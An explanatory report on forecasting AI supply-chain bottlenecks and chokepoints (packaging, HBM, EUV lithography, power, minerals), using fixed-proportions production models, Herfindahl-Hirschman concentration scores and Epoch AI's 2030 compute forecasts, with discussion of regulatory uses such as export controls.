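# Forecasting the bottlenecks of AI development and using the forecasts in regulation

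## What makes a technology a bottleneck for AI?

Building an artificial intelligence system takes specialised chips, memory, electricity, data and skilled people. Each of these inputs comes from an industry or labour market with its own delays, so one usually runs short before the others. That input is a bottleneck, because its supply limits how much AI anyone can build or run. AI companies try to forecast the next bottleneck because adding supply can take years. Governments are also interested because some inputs come from only one or a few firms. A state with authority over such a firm can withhold its product from a rival or use its sales records to track who is building what.

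### The chain of inputs

A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find those numbers by training, in which computers run huge amounts of text, images or other material through the model and adjust the numbers a little each time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs, which are data, the material used in training; algorithms, the methods used to design the model and adjust its numbers; and compute, or computing power. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. People with the right skills have to produce or arrange all three inputs. Training uses more compute than any other part of development, but a model still needs compute after release because the company runs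 many copies at once to serve its users.

Compute comes from data centres, buildings full of computers with the cabling, cooling and heavy electricity supply they need. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that many AI companies rent space in the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The calculations run on accelerators, chips designed to do very many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the most common, but Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Accelerators differ a good deal in computing capacity, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

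Nvidia designs its accelerators and leaves the manufacturing to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide to the research group's data on chip supply, divides the work into three parts:

- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory in stacks that sit beside the logic die and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
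- Advanced packaging joins dies and memory stacks into one accelerator, on a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than ordinary packaging can provide. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process it calls CoWoS.

The parts also have to arrive in order. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and does the packaging about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory must be available by the time of packaging.

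Chip factories depend in turn on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Two generations are in use, DUV and the newer, finer EUV, and the latest chips require EUV. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines. Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, but the OECD notes that neither has a working EUV product. Chip designers also depend on specialised software from a handful of vendors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the supply chain up to refined minerals such as gallium, which comes almost entirely from China.

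To power a data centre, a developer needs power stations with spare output, as well as transformers, transmission lines and a grid connection, each of which has a separate waiting list.

Data and methods are not physical, so ten companies can train on the same text or use the same published technique without leaving less for the others, whereas a memory stack can only be in one accelerator. Sastry and colleagues stress that this makes data and algorithms hard to control. But new methods still require researchers and experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of whether AI progress can feed on itself, lists human labour, data and the compute for experiments among the things that could hold progress back.

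The term "supply chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracts relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and describes the result as a network. An organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and the other is downstream of it. The same firm can be both upstream and downstream, and some paths loop back, as when a developer uses data from its users to improve its next model. The map leaves out private deals, which public documents do not mention, and is most detailed around the large model developers where the search began.

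### Bottleneck, chokepoint and control point

Writers often use "bottleneck" and "chokepoint" interchangeably. Cen and colleagues, for example, use both words for places where a few organisations control the flow of something that others need. Distinguishing the two helps with both forecasting and regulation.

A *bottleneck* is the input whose supply limits how much AI companies can build or run at a given time. Whether an input is a bottleneck depends on how much of it there is, how much each unit of output takes, and how plentiful the other inputs are.

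A *chokepoint* is an input with very few suppliers and no ready replacement, so whoever controls it can deny it to others. Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs, said in a 2022 interview with the Japan Economic Foundation that a chokepoint is something a country cannot easily get anywhere else. He contrasted this with Australian coal. If Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese firms would complain, but they would buy it from another country at a higher price.

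A *control point* is the place in the supply chain where a government chooses to apply a rule. The government may choose it for reasons that have little to do with scarcity or the number of suppliers. For instance, it might regulate data centres because they are large and hard to hide.

Electricity is the clearest case of a bottleneck without a chokepoint. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides from the International Energy Agency, puts gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines on the same timeline of obstacles to new data centres as memory and advanced packaging. In the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two in 2008, by the figures Akimitsu cites. Yet no one firm sells America its electricity, and Akimitsu, who calculates an index of market concentration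 for many other layers of the chain, gives none here: the limit lies in physical construction and the pace of approvals. (A particular component can still be a tight market of its own. "Electricity" is a broad label.)

A technology can have only one maker without being the main bottleneck. ASML has been the only maker of EUV machines throughout the AI boom, and every advanced logic die requires them. But when accelerator production reached its limits in 2024 and 2025, the inputs in shortest supply were first packaging and then memory. Epoch AI judges that logic dies, the part that most obviously depends on EUV, were a less severe constraint. Customers reportedly even offered to buy EUV machines for SK Hynix to help it make more memory.

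An input can of course be both. TSMC's packaging was, in late 2024, scarce and nearly without an alternative.

### The fixed-proportions model

A very simple piece of economics makes the difference exact. Some goods need their inputs in set amounts: a car takes one steering wheel and four tyres, and a fifth tyre is no help if the wheel is missing. For such goods,

$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}, \frac{x_2}{a_2}, \ldots\right)$$

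where $x_1$ is the available amount of the first input and $a_1$ is the amount that one unit of output requires. Each fraction is the output that one input would allow if everything else were unlimited. The smallest fraction is the actual output, and the input it belongs to is the bottleneck. Economists also call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief.

A hypothetical accelerator needs two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot. In one month, its maker can get 1,000 dies, 3,600 stacks and 400 slots. The other rows of the table use different supply figures.

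| Monthly supply | Dies allow | Stacks allow | Slots allow | Accelerators built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dies, 3,600 stacks, 400 slots | 500 | 450 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 more dies | 600 | 450 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 more slots instead | 500 | 450 | 500 | 450 |
| 100 more slots and 800 more stacks | 500 | 550 | 500 | 500 |

At the start, packaging is the bottleneck. Two hundred more dies would go into storage without raising output. A hundred more packaging slots add only 50 accelerators, because memory runs out at 450. With more memory as well, output reaches 500, where dies and slots run out together, so adding only one of them would not raise output further. A forecaster who looked only at the first row would correctly identify packaging as the bottleneck but would expect the 100 extra slots to add 100 accelerators, twice the actual gain.

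Accelerator production went through something like the first steps of this. TSMC expanded packaging during 2025, and memory grew scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. Memory was still short in November 2026, when the head of the Taiwanese memory firm Team Group did not expect supply and demand to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

The same arithmetic shows how a chokepoint differs from a bottleneck. An input is a bottleneck if a little more of it would let the maker build more, and a chokepoint if the maker could lose all of it at once. In the first row, the maker uses 800 of its 1,000 dies, so the die supplier could lose a fifth of its production without reducing accelerator output. But if that supplier is the only one and refuses to sell, output falls to zero, so an input with plenty of slack can still be a chokepoint. If electricity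 were the bottleneck and forty firms supplied equal shares of it, a boycott by one firm would cut output by only 2.5 per cent.

Prices are a poor guide to the danger of losing an input. If an input accounts for 0.1 per cent of the cost of an accelerator and its price triples, the accelerator costs only 0.2 per cent more, but without the input the accelerator can't be made at all. Akimitsu makes this argument about gallium, which is a negligible share of a chip's cost, and concludes that the threat from such an input is losing it rather than paying more for it.

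### Running the chips, and where the model stops working

Finished accelerators are themselves an input, and they need power. *Position* (2026), a paper on how data centres turn electricity into text, applies the fixed-proportions model to this stage. Its unit of output is the token, a word or piece of a word. In simplified form, *Position* (2026) has

$$\text{tokens per second} = \min\left(\frac{K}{c}, \frac{P}{e}\right) \times U$$

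where $K$ is the compute the chips really deliver, in FLOP per second, $c$ is the FLOP that one token takes, $P$ is the power that reaches the computers, $e$ is the energy per token, and $U$ is the fraction of this ceiling that the operator manages to use. The quality of the answers and the speed of response have to stay fixed, or the tokens are not comparable.

By the paper's figures, a site with average overhead for cooling and other losses must draw 15.6 megawatts to deliver 10 to its computers. A model of about 65 billion numbers, run in the standard way on H100s, uses roughly 3.5 joules per token, so 10 megawatts would allow at most 2.9 million tokens a second. Storing the model's numbers less precisely cuts the energy to about 1.2 joules per token, which raises the limit to 8.3 million tokens a second without any added power. This threefold gain is only approximate because the two measurements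 come from different set-ups, and the operator benefits only to the extent that the chips can process the extra tokens.

When power is the binding limit, chips sit unused. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in autumn 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in, because it could not finish buildings close to power fast enough, TechRadar reported. Another shipment of accelerators would have helped Microsoft as little as the 200 extra dies in the table.

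*Position* offers the fixed-proportions model as a local approximation for the short run, when an operator can't change its equipment. The model is less suited to forecasts that look more than a year or so ahead, because people redesign things over longer periods. Economists call how readily buyers can switch between inputs the elasticity of substitution. Fixed proportions are the extreme case in which this elasticity is zero, and the higher it is in a real industry, the less the loss of one input hurts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that whether AI research has a bottleneck at all depends on whether more AI labour can substitute for scarce experimental compute or each needs the other.

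The supply available to AI companies can also grow, even in the short run, if they can outbid other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products like phones and computers. An AI company short of dies could therefore outbid a phone maker for them, but one short of packaging had almost no buyers outside AI to outbid and had to wait for TSMC to build more capacity. The $x$ in the formula is the amount AI companies can obtain, which may be much more than they bought last year.

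### Why regulators care

A government may study this chain for several reasons. It may want to deny an input to a rival, usually through an export control, a rule that requires a licence to send a good, a technology or a service abroad. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) calls a state's power to shut an adversary out of a network the "chokepoint effect". It also describes a "panopticon effect", the ability to gather information from a network's central points. A regulator may want this ability too, because chip sales and large data centres leave traces that reveal who is building what. It may also want a threshold that places legal duties on the largest projects and spares everyone else. Compute is a candidate because companies can measure and report it, and Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring developers and cloud providers to do so. Or the government may fear being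 cut off and want a supply of its own. The relevant part of the chain can differ depending on the aim. Denial requires a chokepoint, while a reporting threshold requires only a quantity that officials can count and that rises with the size of the project. A country worried about its own supply has to consider bottlenecks as well as chokepoints, since a shortage can stop its data centres without any hostile act.

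## How do analysts find the narrow points in the supply chain?

A chokepoint may lie several steps behind the product that depends on it, so analysts trace the supply chain backwards. They list the product's inputs, then the inputs of each input, and at every step record the firms, their home countries and their market shares. Official statistics can't replace this work. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* that trade and input-output tables describe whole industries, which is too coarse to show which firms depend on which.

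### Tracing a chip back to its inputs

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) identified the narrow points in the supply chain for advanced chips in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. Most of the study's figures date from 2019 and are now out of date, but later work has kept its structure.

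One branch of the supply chain shows the method. To make a layer of a logic die, a factory deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate with the circuit pattern on it, and other tools then etch the pattern into the film. The list for this step includes the lithography machine, the photoresist, the photomask and the "track", a tool that coats, develops and bakes the photoresist. ASML makes the EUV lithography machines. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to lesser-known chokepoints, Lin reports that two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, held 96 per cent of the market for tracks used with advanced lithography.

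The photomask has inputs too. Mask makers mostly draw the pattern with electron-beam machines. SemiAnalysis' *Austria's Silent Monopolies On Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the Austrian firm IMS Nanofabrication's share of multi-beam machines at over 95 per cent. Analysts can trace an accelerator back to IMS in three steps: logic die, photomask, mask writer.

An analyst tracing suppliers has no natural place to stop. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, and an analyst who stops at its maker, ASML, would miss the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. ASML has bought the suppliers of some parts and, the OECD notes, took a 24.9 per cent stake in the Zeiss subsidiary.

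CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory later turned the study into data that anyone can search. Its *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* has one table of inputs, one of firms and countries, and one that gives each supplier's share of each input where a figure exists. Another table records which inputs go into others and which are subtypes of others (an EUV machine is a type of lithography machine). The Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* displays the data as a diagram and shades an input darkest when firms from a single country hold more than 75 per cent of the market.

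The shading highlights inputs that rarely make the news, such as wafer bonders, which join silicon wafers together. By Lin's figures, EV Group of Austria had 83 per cent of the market for bonding and aligning tools, and SUSS MicroTec of Germany had another 13 per cent. That market was worth $140 million in 2019, compared with $3.1 billion for EUV machines. Yet SemiAnalysis writes that every advanced maker of logic and memory chips relies on products from EV Group and IMS. Lin suggests that policymakers, who gave this part of the chain little attention in the early American export controls, might reconsider it.

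The 75 per cent line is a convention. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), an industry briefing, calls a step a chokepoint when one region has a share above 65 per cent. Khan and colleagues set no percentage and call an input a chokepoint for China if advanced chips require it, only the United States and its allies produce it, and Chinese firms have little or no ability to make it. Under that definition, an input can be a chokepoint for one country and an asset for another.

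### Putting a number on concentration

A cut-off for the largest share ignores everyone else in the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) counts all the suppliers. To compute it, take each supplier's share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + \ldots$$

A market with a single supplier has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Suppose one firm does 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging. Its share contributes 90² = 8,100. A single rival with the other 10 per cent would add 100, while ten rivals with 1 per cent each would add 10. The HHI must therefore lie between 8,100 and 8,200, so an analyst can estimate it closely without knowing anything about the small firms.

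Dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. An HHI of 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 such suppliers. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which is equivalent to about 5.6.

Akimitsu, whose working paper appeared in August 2026, put the layers of the AI supply chain on this one scale:

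| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
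| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

In memory, three firms with shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give a score of 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. For packaging, Akimitsu uses the lower bound, as in the calculation above.

The paper's main claim is that concentration increases further up the supply chain. By this measure, the most concentrated layers in the table are machines, materials and manufacturing steps that most AI users have never heard of. AI models are the least concentrated layer, although public debate is mostly about whether a few companies will dominate them.

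This is generally true, but there are exceptions. Copper mining is about as far upstream as the chain goes, yet it scores only 1,206, close to the figure for models. Akimitsu gives no HHI for accelerators but reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of them, which implies a score of at least 7,396, well above the score for the memory that goes into them.

A more serious problem is that the table mixes two units. The gallium score treats each country as one supplier, while the scores above it count companies. Counting by country throughout changes several scores considerably. Akimitsu's model figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. In July 2026 Chinese models drew about 66 per cent of its activity and American ones 33, which raises the score for models from 1,150 to about 5,450. Cloud scores at least 3,969, because the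 three largest cloud companies are all American. Memory rises to about 6,600, because two of its three makers are South Korean. Design software changes most, to at least 9,216, because American firms had 96 per cent of the market in Khan and colleagues' 2019 figures. The scores for packaging and EUV barely change.

When analysts count countries instead of companies, the trend along the supply chain is much weaker, and design software is a large exception to it. The right count depends on the risk. A start-up that fears a price rise from its cloud provider needs to know how many other companies it could use, while a government that fears a foreign export ban needs the number of countries. Akimitsu discusses this distinction for models, treating the company count as a matter for competition law and the country count as one for foreign policy, but the headline comparison still combines the two.

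(OpenRouter is also a narrow sample. It doesn't record people who use a chatbot through its maker's own app, and Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy.)

### In the ground or at the refinery

For minerals, Akimitsu asks whether the concentration comes from geology. If one country has all the ore, others can do little about it. If many countries have ore but only one processes it, the others could in principle build their own plants. The paper therefore computes the HHI by country at three stages. The first is reserves, the ore that miners could extract profitably with today's prices and technology.

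| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The score rises at each stage for all four. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's supply. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either.

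Gallium has no ore of its own, but refineries can recover it as a by-product when they turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce the metal but stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu concludes that such chokepoints were "built, not found", and that other countries could build capacity too, though it would take years.

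The numbers support that conclusion better than the narrower idea that concentration arises at the refinery. Most of the increase in concentration comes between the mine and the refinery for copper and rare earths, but between the ground and the mine for graphite and cobalt. Four minerals are a small sample, and for all but copper, the refining score is a year older than the mining score and comes from a different source.

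### Where does the market end?

How concentrated a market looks depends on how analysts define it. Akimitsu reports that five firms have 70 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. If they were of equal size, they would contribute only 980 to the HHI. For lithography equipment alone, CSET puts the Dutch share at 79 per cent and the Japanese share at 17 per cent in 2024, which gives an HHI of at least 6,530. For EUV machines, which only ASML makes, the HHI is 10,000. All three figures correctly describe markets in which ASML sells, but a reader who saw only one could be either reassured or alarmed, depending on which it was.

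Akimitsu acknowledges the problem, citing research in which concentration among American sellers rose nationally but fell locally over the same years. But the paper argues that the choice of boundary is "already settled" for the AI layers, because each is a single production step that a user can't work around, so a narrow boundary is correct.

That argument assumes that buyers have no way round the step, which is a fairly safe assumption for EUV. Lin mentions widespread reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made seven-nanometre chips with older DUV machines, so some buyers can evidently do without EUV, with some disadvantage. But ASML also had 91 per cent of the market for the best DUV machines, against Nikon's 9. A market of those machines alone would still score 8,362, so it hardly matters here whether the market is defined to include them.

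The definition of the market could matter a lot for packaging. Akimitsu's 90 per cent is TSMC's share of "advanced (CoWoS) packaging", and CoWoS is the name of TSMC's own process. The OECD reports that Samsung and Intel have also built up capacity for packaging advanced chips, and that public information on market shares is limited. If TSMC's share of a somewhat wider market were 70 per cent, its contribution to the HHI would be 4,900 instead of 8,100, because the HHI squares each share and so magnifies any error in a large one. TSMC's packaging may still be hard to replace, but the HHI can't show whether it is.

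A trivial product can also have a high score. In 2019 the United States was the only producer of wafer-marking systems, lasers that write an identifier on each wafer, so the HHI was 10,000, the same as for EUV. But the entire market was worth about $500,000, and Khan and colleagues judged that China and others could readily develop the technology. The HHI measures how few suppliers there are but not how hard they are to replace, and a chokepoint depends on both.

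Overly broad categories can hide a supplier. For electron-beam lithography as a whole, Lin lists two Japanese firms, JEOL and NuFlare, with a combined share of 91 per cent. IMS, an Austrian firm with a near-monopoly of multi-beam mask writers, isn't among the leading firms that Khan and colleagues name for mask-making tools. An analyst who consulted only that category would have looked for the maker of these machines in Japan.

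### Old figures and missing suppliers

Market shares describe past sales. CSET calls them a "lagging indicator" of innovation and warns against using them to judge what a particular company can do. For example, a firm with a working prototype but no customers has a market share of zero. CSET's data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own factories.

The data can be years out of date. The Explorer went online in October 2022, mostly with figures from 2019, and the Observatory didn't replace most of them until July 2025. In the meantime, China's share of the tools that polish wafers flat jumped from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023. In dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, China gained 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2024 and drew level with Japan at 35 per cent.

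The old figures stayed more accurate for machines that are harder to build. American firms' share of equipment for physical vapour deposition, a way of laying down thin films, was 92 per cent in the old data and 86 per cent in the new. China's share of lithography barely changed. Out-of-date shares are most misleading where the technology is simple enough for newcomers to enter quickly.

A supplier's nationality can be uncertain as well. In the older data, American firms held 90 per cent of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which Lin describes as a particularly significant chokepoint. One of those firms, Mattson Technology, is based in the United States, but Beijing E-Town, a Chinese investor, had owned it since 2016. The Explorer now assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent. That deals with cases like Mattson, but it doesn't show where a company's factories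 are, which matters if the danger is an earthquake or a blockade.

The largest gap in the data concerns the suppliers of suppliers. Köse and colleagues used a language model to extract who sells to whom from 170 million pages of semiconductor firms' websites, then compared the results with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database that many researchers use. Among firms that appear in both, the database was missing about 78 per cent of the 1,692 supply links found on the websites.

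Some of the links missing from the database will be misreadings by the model, since roughly one in ten of its positive results was wrong when the researchers checked them against human judgements. But about seven-eighths of the database's 3,031 links among the same firms were also missing from the websites. Neither source is close to complete, so an analyst who finds only one supplier in a database can't conclude that there is only one, or that this supplier has no fragile supplier of its own.

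Analysts can't see the whole supply chain, partly for legal reasons. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk about the project that became the map of 9,700 organisations, Cen (2025) said that confidentiality clauses in contracts hide many relationships. Companies also disclose different things in different documents, so a press release and a stock-market filing may describe the same deal differently. Better software can reconcile the two, but a government would have to require disclosure to reveal deals that neither mentions.

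### Lists of critical technologies

Governments also publish lists of critical technologies, which officials usually compile by consultation rather than by tracing supply chains. In the United States, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council collects proposals from across the federal government. Its February 2024 list has 18 areas, each with several subfields. The European Commission's October 2023 list has ten areas. The Commission's criteria, which did not include the number of suppliers, were how far a technology could transform other fields, whether it had both civilian and military uses, and whether someone could misuse it to violate human rights.

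Such lists help show what a government cares about, but they are much less useful to an official deciding which machine should need an export licence. Both lists treat semiconductors as one area and go into little more detail than "manufacturing equipment", which covers EUV machines, wafer bonders and wafer-marking lasers. The European Union has a more detailed exercise under way. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) describes how an alliance of chip companies, member states and the Commission maps Europe's part of the chain and enters the opportunities and risks in a matrix.

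Tracing can produce an unhelpfully long list too. When Lin selected the United States and six of its partners in the Explorer, most of the segments turned dark blue. Lin then had to sort them using other information, such as how complex each tool is and who else makes it. Japan, for instance, had 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that store and move wafers around a factory. But the Explorer describes them as relatively simple, and firms in five other countries, including China, already make them.

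## Which input will run short first, and how good have the forecasts been?

To forecast a shortage, analysts have to estimate how much of an input suppliers will produce and how much AI companies will want, because market shares only show who supplies it. Epoch AI published a detailed forecast of this kind in August 2024. Its researchers asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030.

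If they did, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2e29 FLOP (2 followed by 29 zeros). That is 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which took around 2e25.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

For each input, the researchers estimated how much would exist in 2030, what share one developer could get, and how large a training run that share would allow. The input that allows the smallest run sets the limit, as in the fixed-proportions model.

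For power, they started from a model whose details were public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts once cooling and supporting equipment are included, which comes to 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but the researchers expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would do four times as much arithmetic per unit of energy. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double that again. Companies would also spread the work over three times as many days. Together these changes divide the power by 24:

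$$\frac{27\ \text{MW} \times 5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5{,}600\ \text{MW}$$

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 gigawatts. At the time, all American data centres together were using about 20.

American data centres had a total capacity of about 40 gigawatts, and the researchers' central estimate was that this would grow by 15 per cent a year, to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Work unrelated to AI would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 per cent of it for one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, a little more than it requires.

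This estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate, because AI gets only the power left over from other uses, and a small percentage change in the total makes a much larger percentage change in what is left. Epoch AI considered growth of 10 to 30 per cent a year achievable. At 10 per cent, the total would reach only 71 gigawatts and leave 11 for AI, of which the leading company could use about 3. At 20 per cent, the company could use about 15. After allowing for this and other uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated the supply for one run at 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

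A single campus would probably get no more than 5 gigawatts, so the larger runs would have to use several sites at once. This is possible because the computers process a batch of examples before adjusting the model's numbers, so distant sites have to exchange results only once per batch. Signals would take only about a tenth of a second to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. The researchers concluded that linking the sites would be a smaller obstacle than finding the power.

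For chips, they assumed production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, in line with the growth of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In their central estimate, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The full range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. They didn't expect logic dies to be the limit, because the 2 million H100s that Nvidia might sell in 2024 would take only about 5 per cent of the output of the production lines that make their dies.

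The third ceiling, which Epoch AI calls the "latency wall", is a limit on speed. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and chips have to exchange results at every layer. Adding chips doesn't remove these delays. Developers can use fewer, bigger batches, but past a certain size the extra examples improve the model very little. If no company is willing to spend more than about nine months on one training run, the delays cap the run at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

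| Input | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Latency | about nine months of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

A fourth ceiling, for training data, was the most uncertain. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

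The order is uncertain because the ranges for power and chips overlap almost entirely. If power turned out near the top of its range and chips near the bottom, chips would be the tighter limit by a wide margin. The researchers made such a mismatch less likely in their simulation by linking the inputs, reasoning that companies that invest heavily in chips will also invest in power. They judged that power would probably run short first but would be easier to expand than chip production. The energy industry has many suppliers, which could probably add 100 gigawatts if they planned three to five years ahead.

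The forecast covers only what is feasible. The researchers did not estimate whether anyone would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run would cost.

### Counting the parts inside the chips

By 2026, Epoch AI could check the chip side of the problem against two years of sales. Its component data cover the accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. For each part, the calculation is

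$$\text{share of supply} = \frac{\text{chips made} \times \text{parts per chip}}{\text{yield} \times \text{world supply}}$$

where the yield is the fraction of parts that survive manufacturing.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, but industry reports put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it totalled about 645,000 wafers for 2025. The researchers estimate that Nvidia's chips needed about 377,000 wafers, or 58 per cent of the total.

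The researchers assign two-thirds of each quarter's packaging and memory to the previous quarter, because chips ship about eight weeks after they are packaged. They also have to count chips that never reached a customer, since these used memory and packaging too. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which corresponds to some 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

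Many of the figures are uncertain, including yields, prices and the mix of chips each company sold. The researchers give each uncertain figure a range, repeatedly draw random values from all the ranges, and report the median result with an interval around it. Their totals are mostly close to those of other analysts. They estimate 187,000 wafers for Nvidia's packaging in 2024, compared with JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, where they estimate 81,000 wafers, compared with 96,000.

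The first version, which Epoch AI published in March 2026, is the source of the 2025 shares given earlier: over 90 per cent for packaging and HBM, and about 12 per cent for logic dies. A later update puts packaging at 87 per cent, HBM at 90 and logic dies at 10. The quarterly figures are more useful for forecasting, because they show the bottleneck moving:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM (by value) |
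|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 99% | 85% |
| Summer 2025 (Q3) | 86% | 92% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 84% | 97% |

The share of a product that AI companies buy doesn't by itself show whether the product is scarce. If it has hardly any use outside AI, they will buy nearly all of it even when it is plentiful. A product can also be scarce when their share is lower. In late 2024 the four American designers took only 64 per cent of HBM, but most of the rest was sold too. Chinese companies were stockpiling before American export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks in December. The shares are convincing evidence of a bottleneck mainly because other evidence supports them. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described packaging as sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025.

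The quarterly numbers are also less certain than the annual ones. Epoch AI calls early 2025 a "fragile quarter" for packaging because in many of the random draws the four designers use more than the world could supply. For HBM, the 97 per cent figure depends on assumptions about when Nvidia bought the memory it held at the end of the year.

### From packaging to power to memory

In 2023 the industry complained mainly about chip packaging, and the shortage was real. TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2024, but AI companies were still using practically all of it at the end of the year. The shortage began to ease only in the spring of 2025, after further expansion.

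TSMC's growth was fairly easy to forecast. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the company expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and planned to add 60 per cent annually through 2026. That implies about 54,000 at the end of 2025 and 87,000 at the end of 2026. Later estimates are 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. TSMC beat its plan, but a forecast based on it would have been roughly right two years ahead.

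The 2024 forecast was less successful on memory. Epoch AI expected packaging and HBM to grow at similar rates, and in 2025 packaging capacity and HBM sales both roughly doubled. Memory still became the bottleneck because each chip needed so much more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the company's sales by late 2025, has 288. In the fixed-proportions formula, Epoch AI had estimated the supply of inputs ($x$) well, but the amount needed per chip ($a$) had changed.

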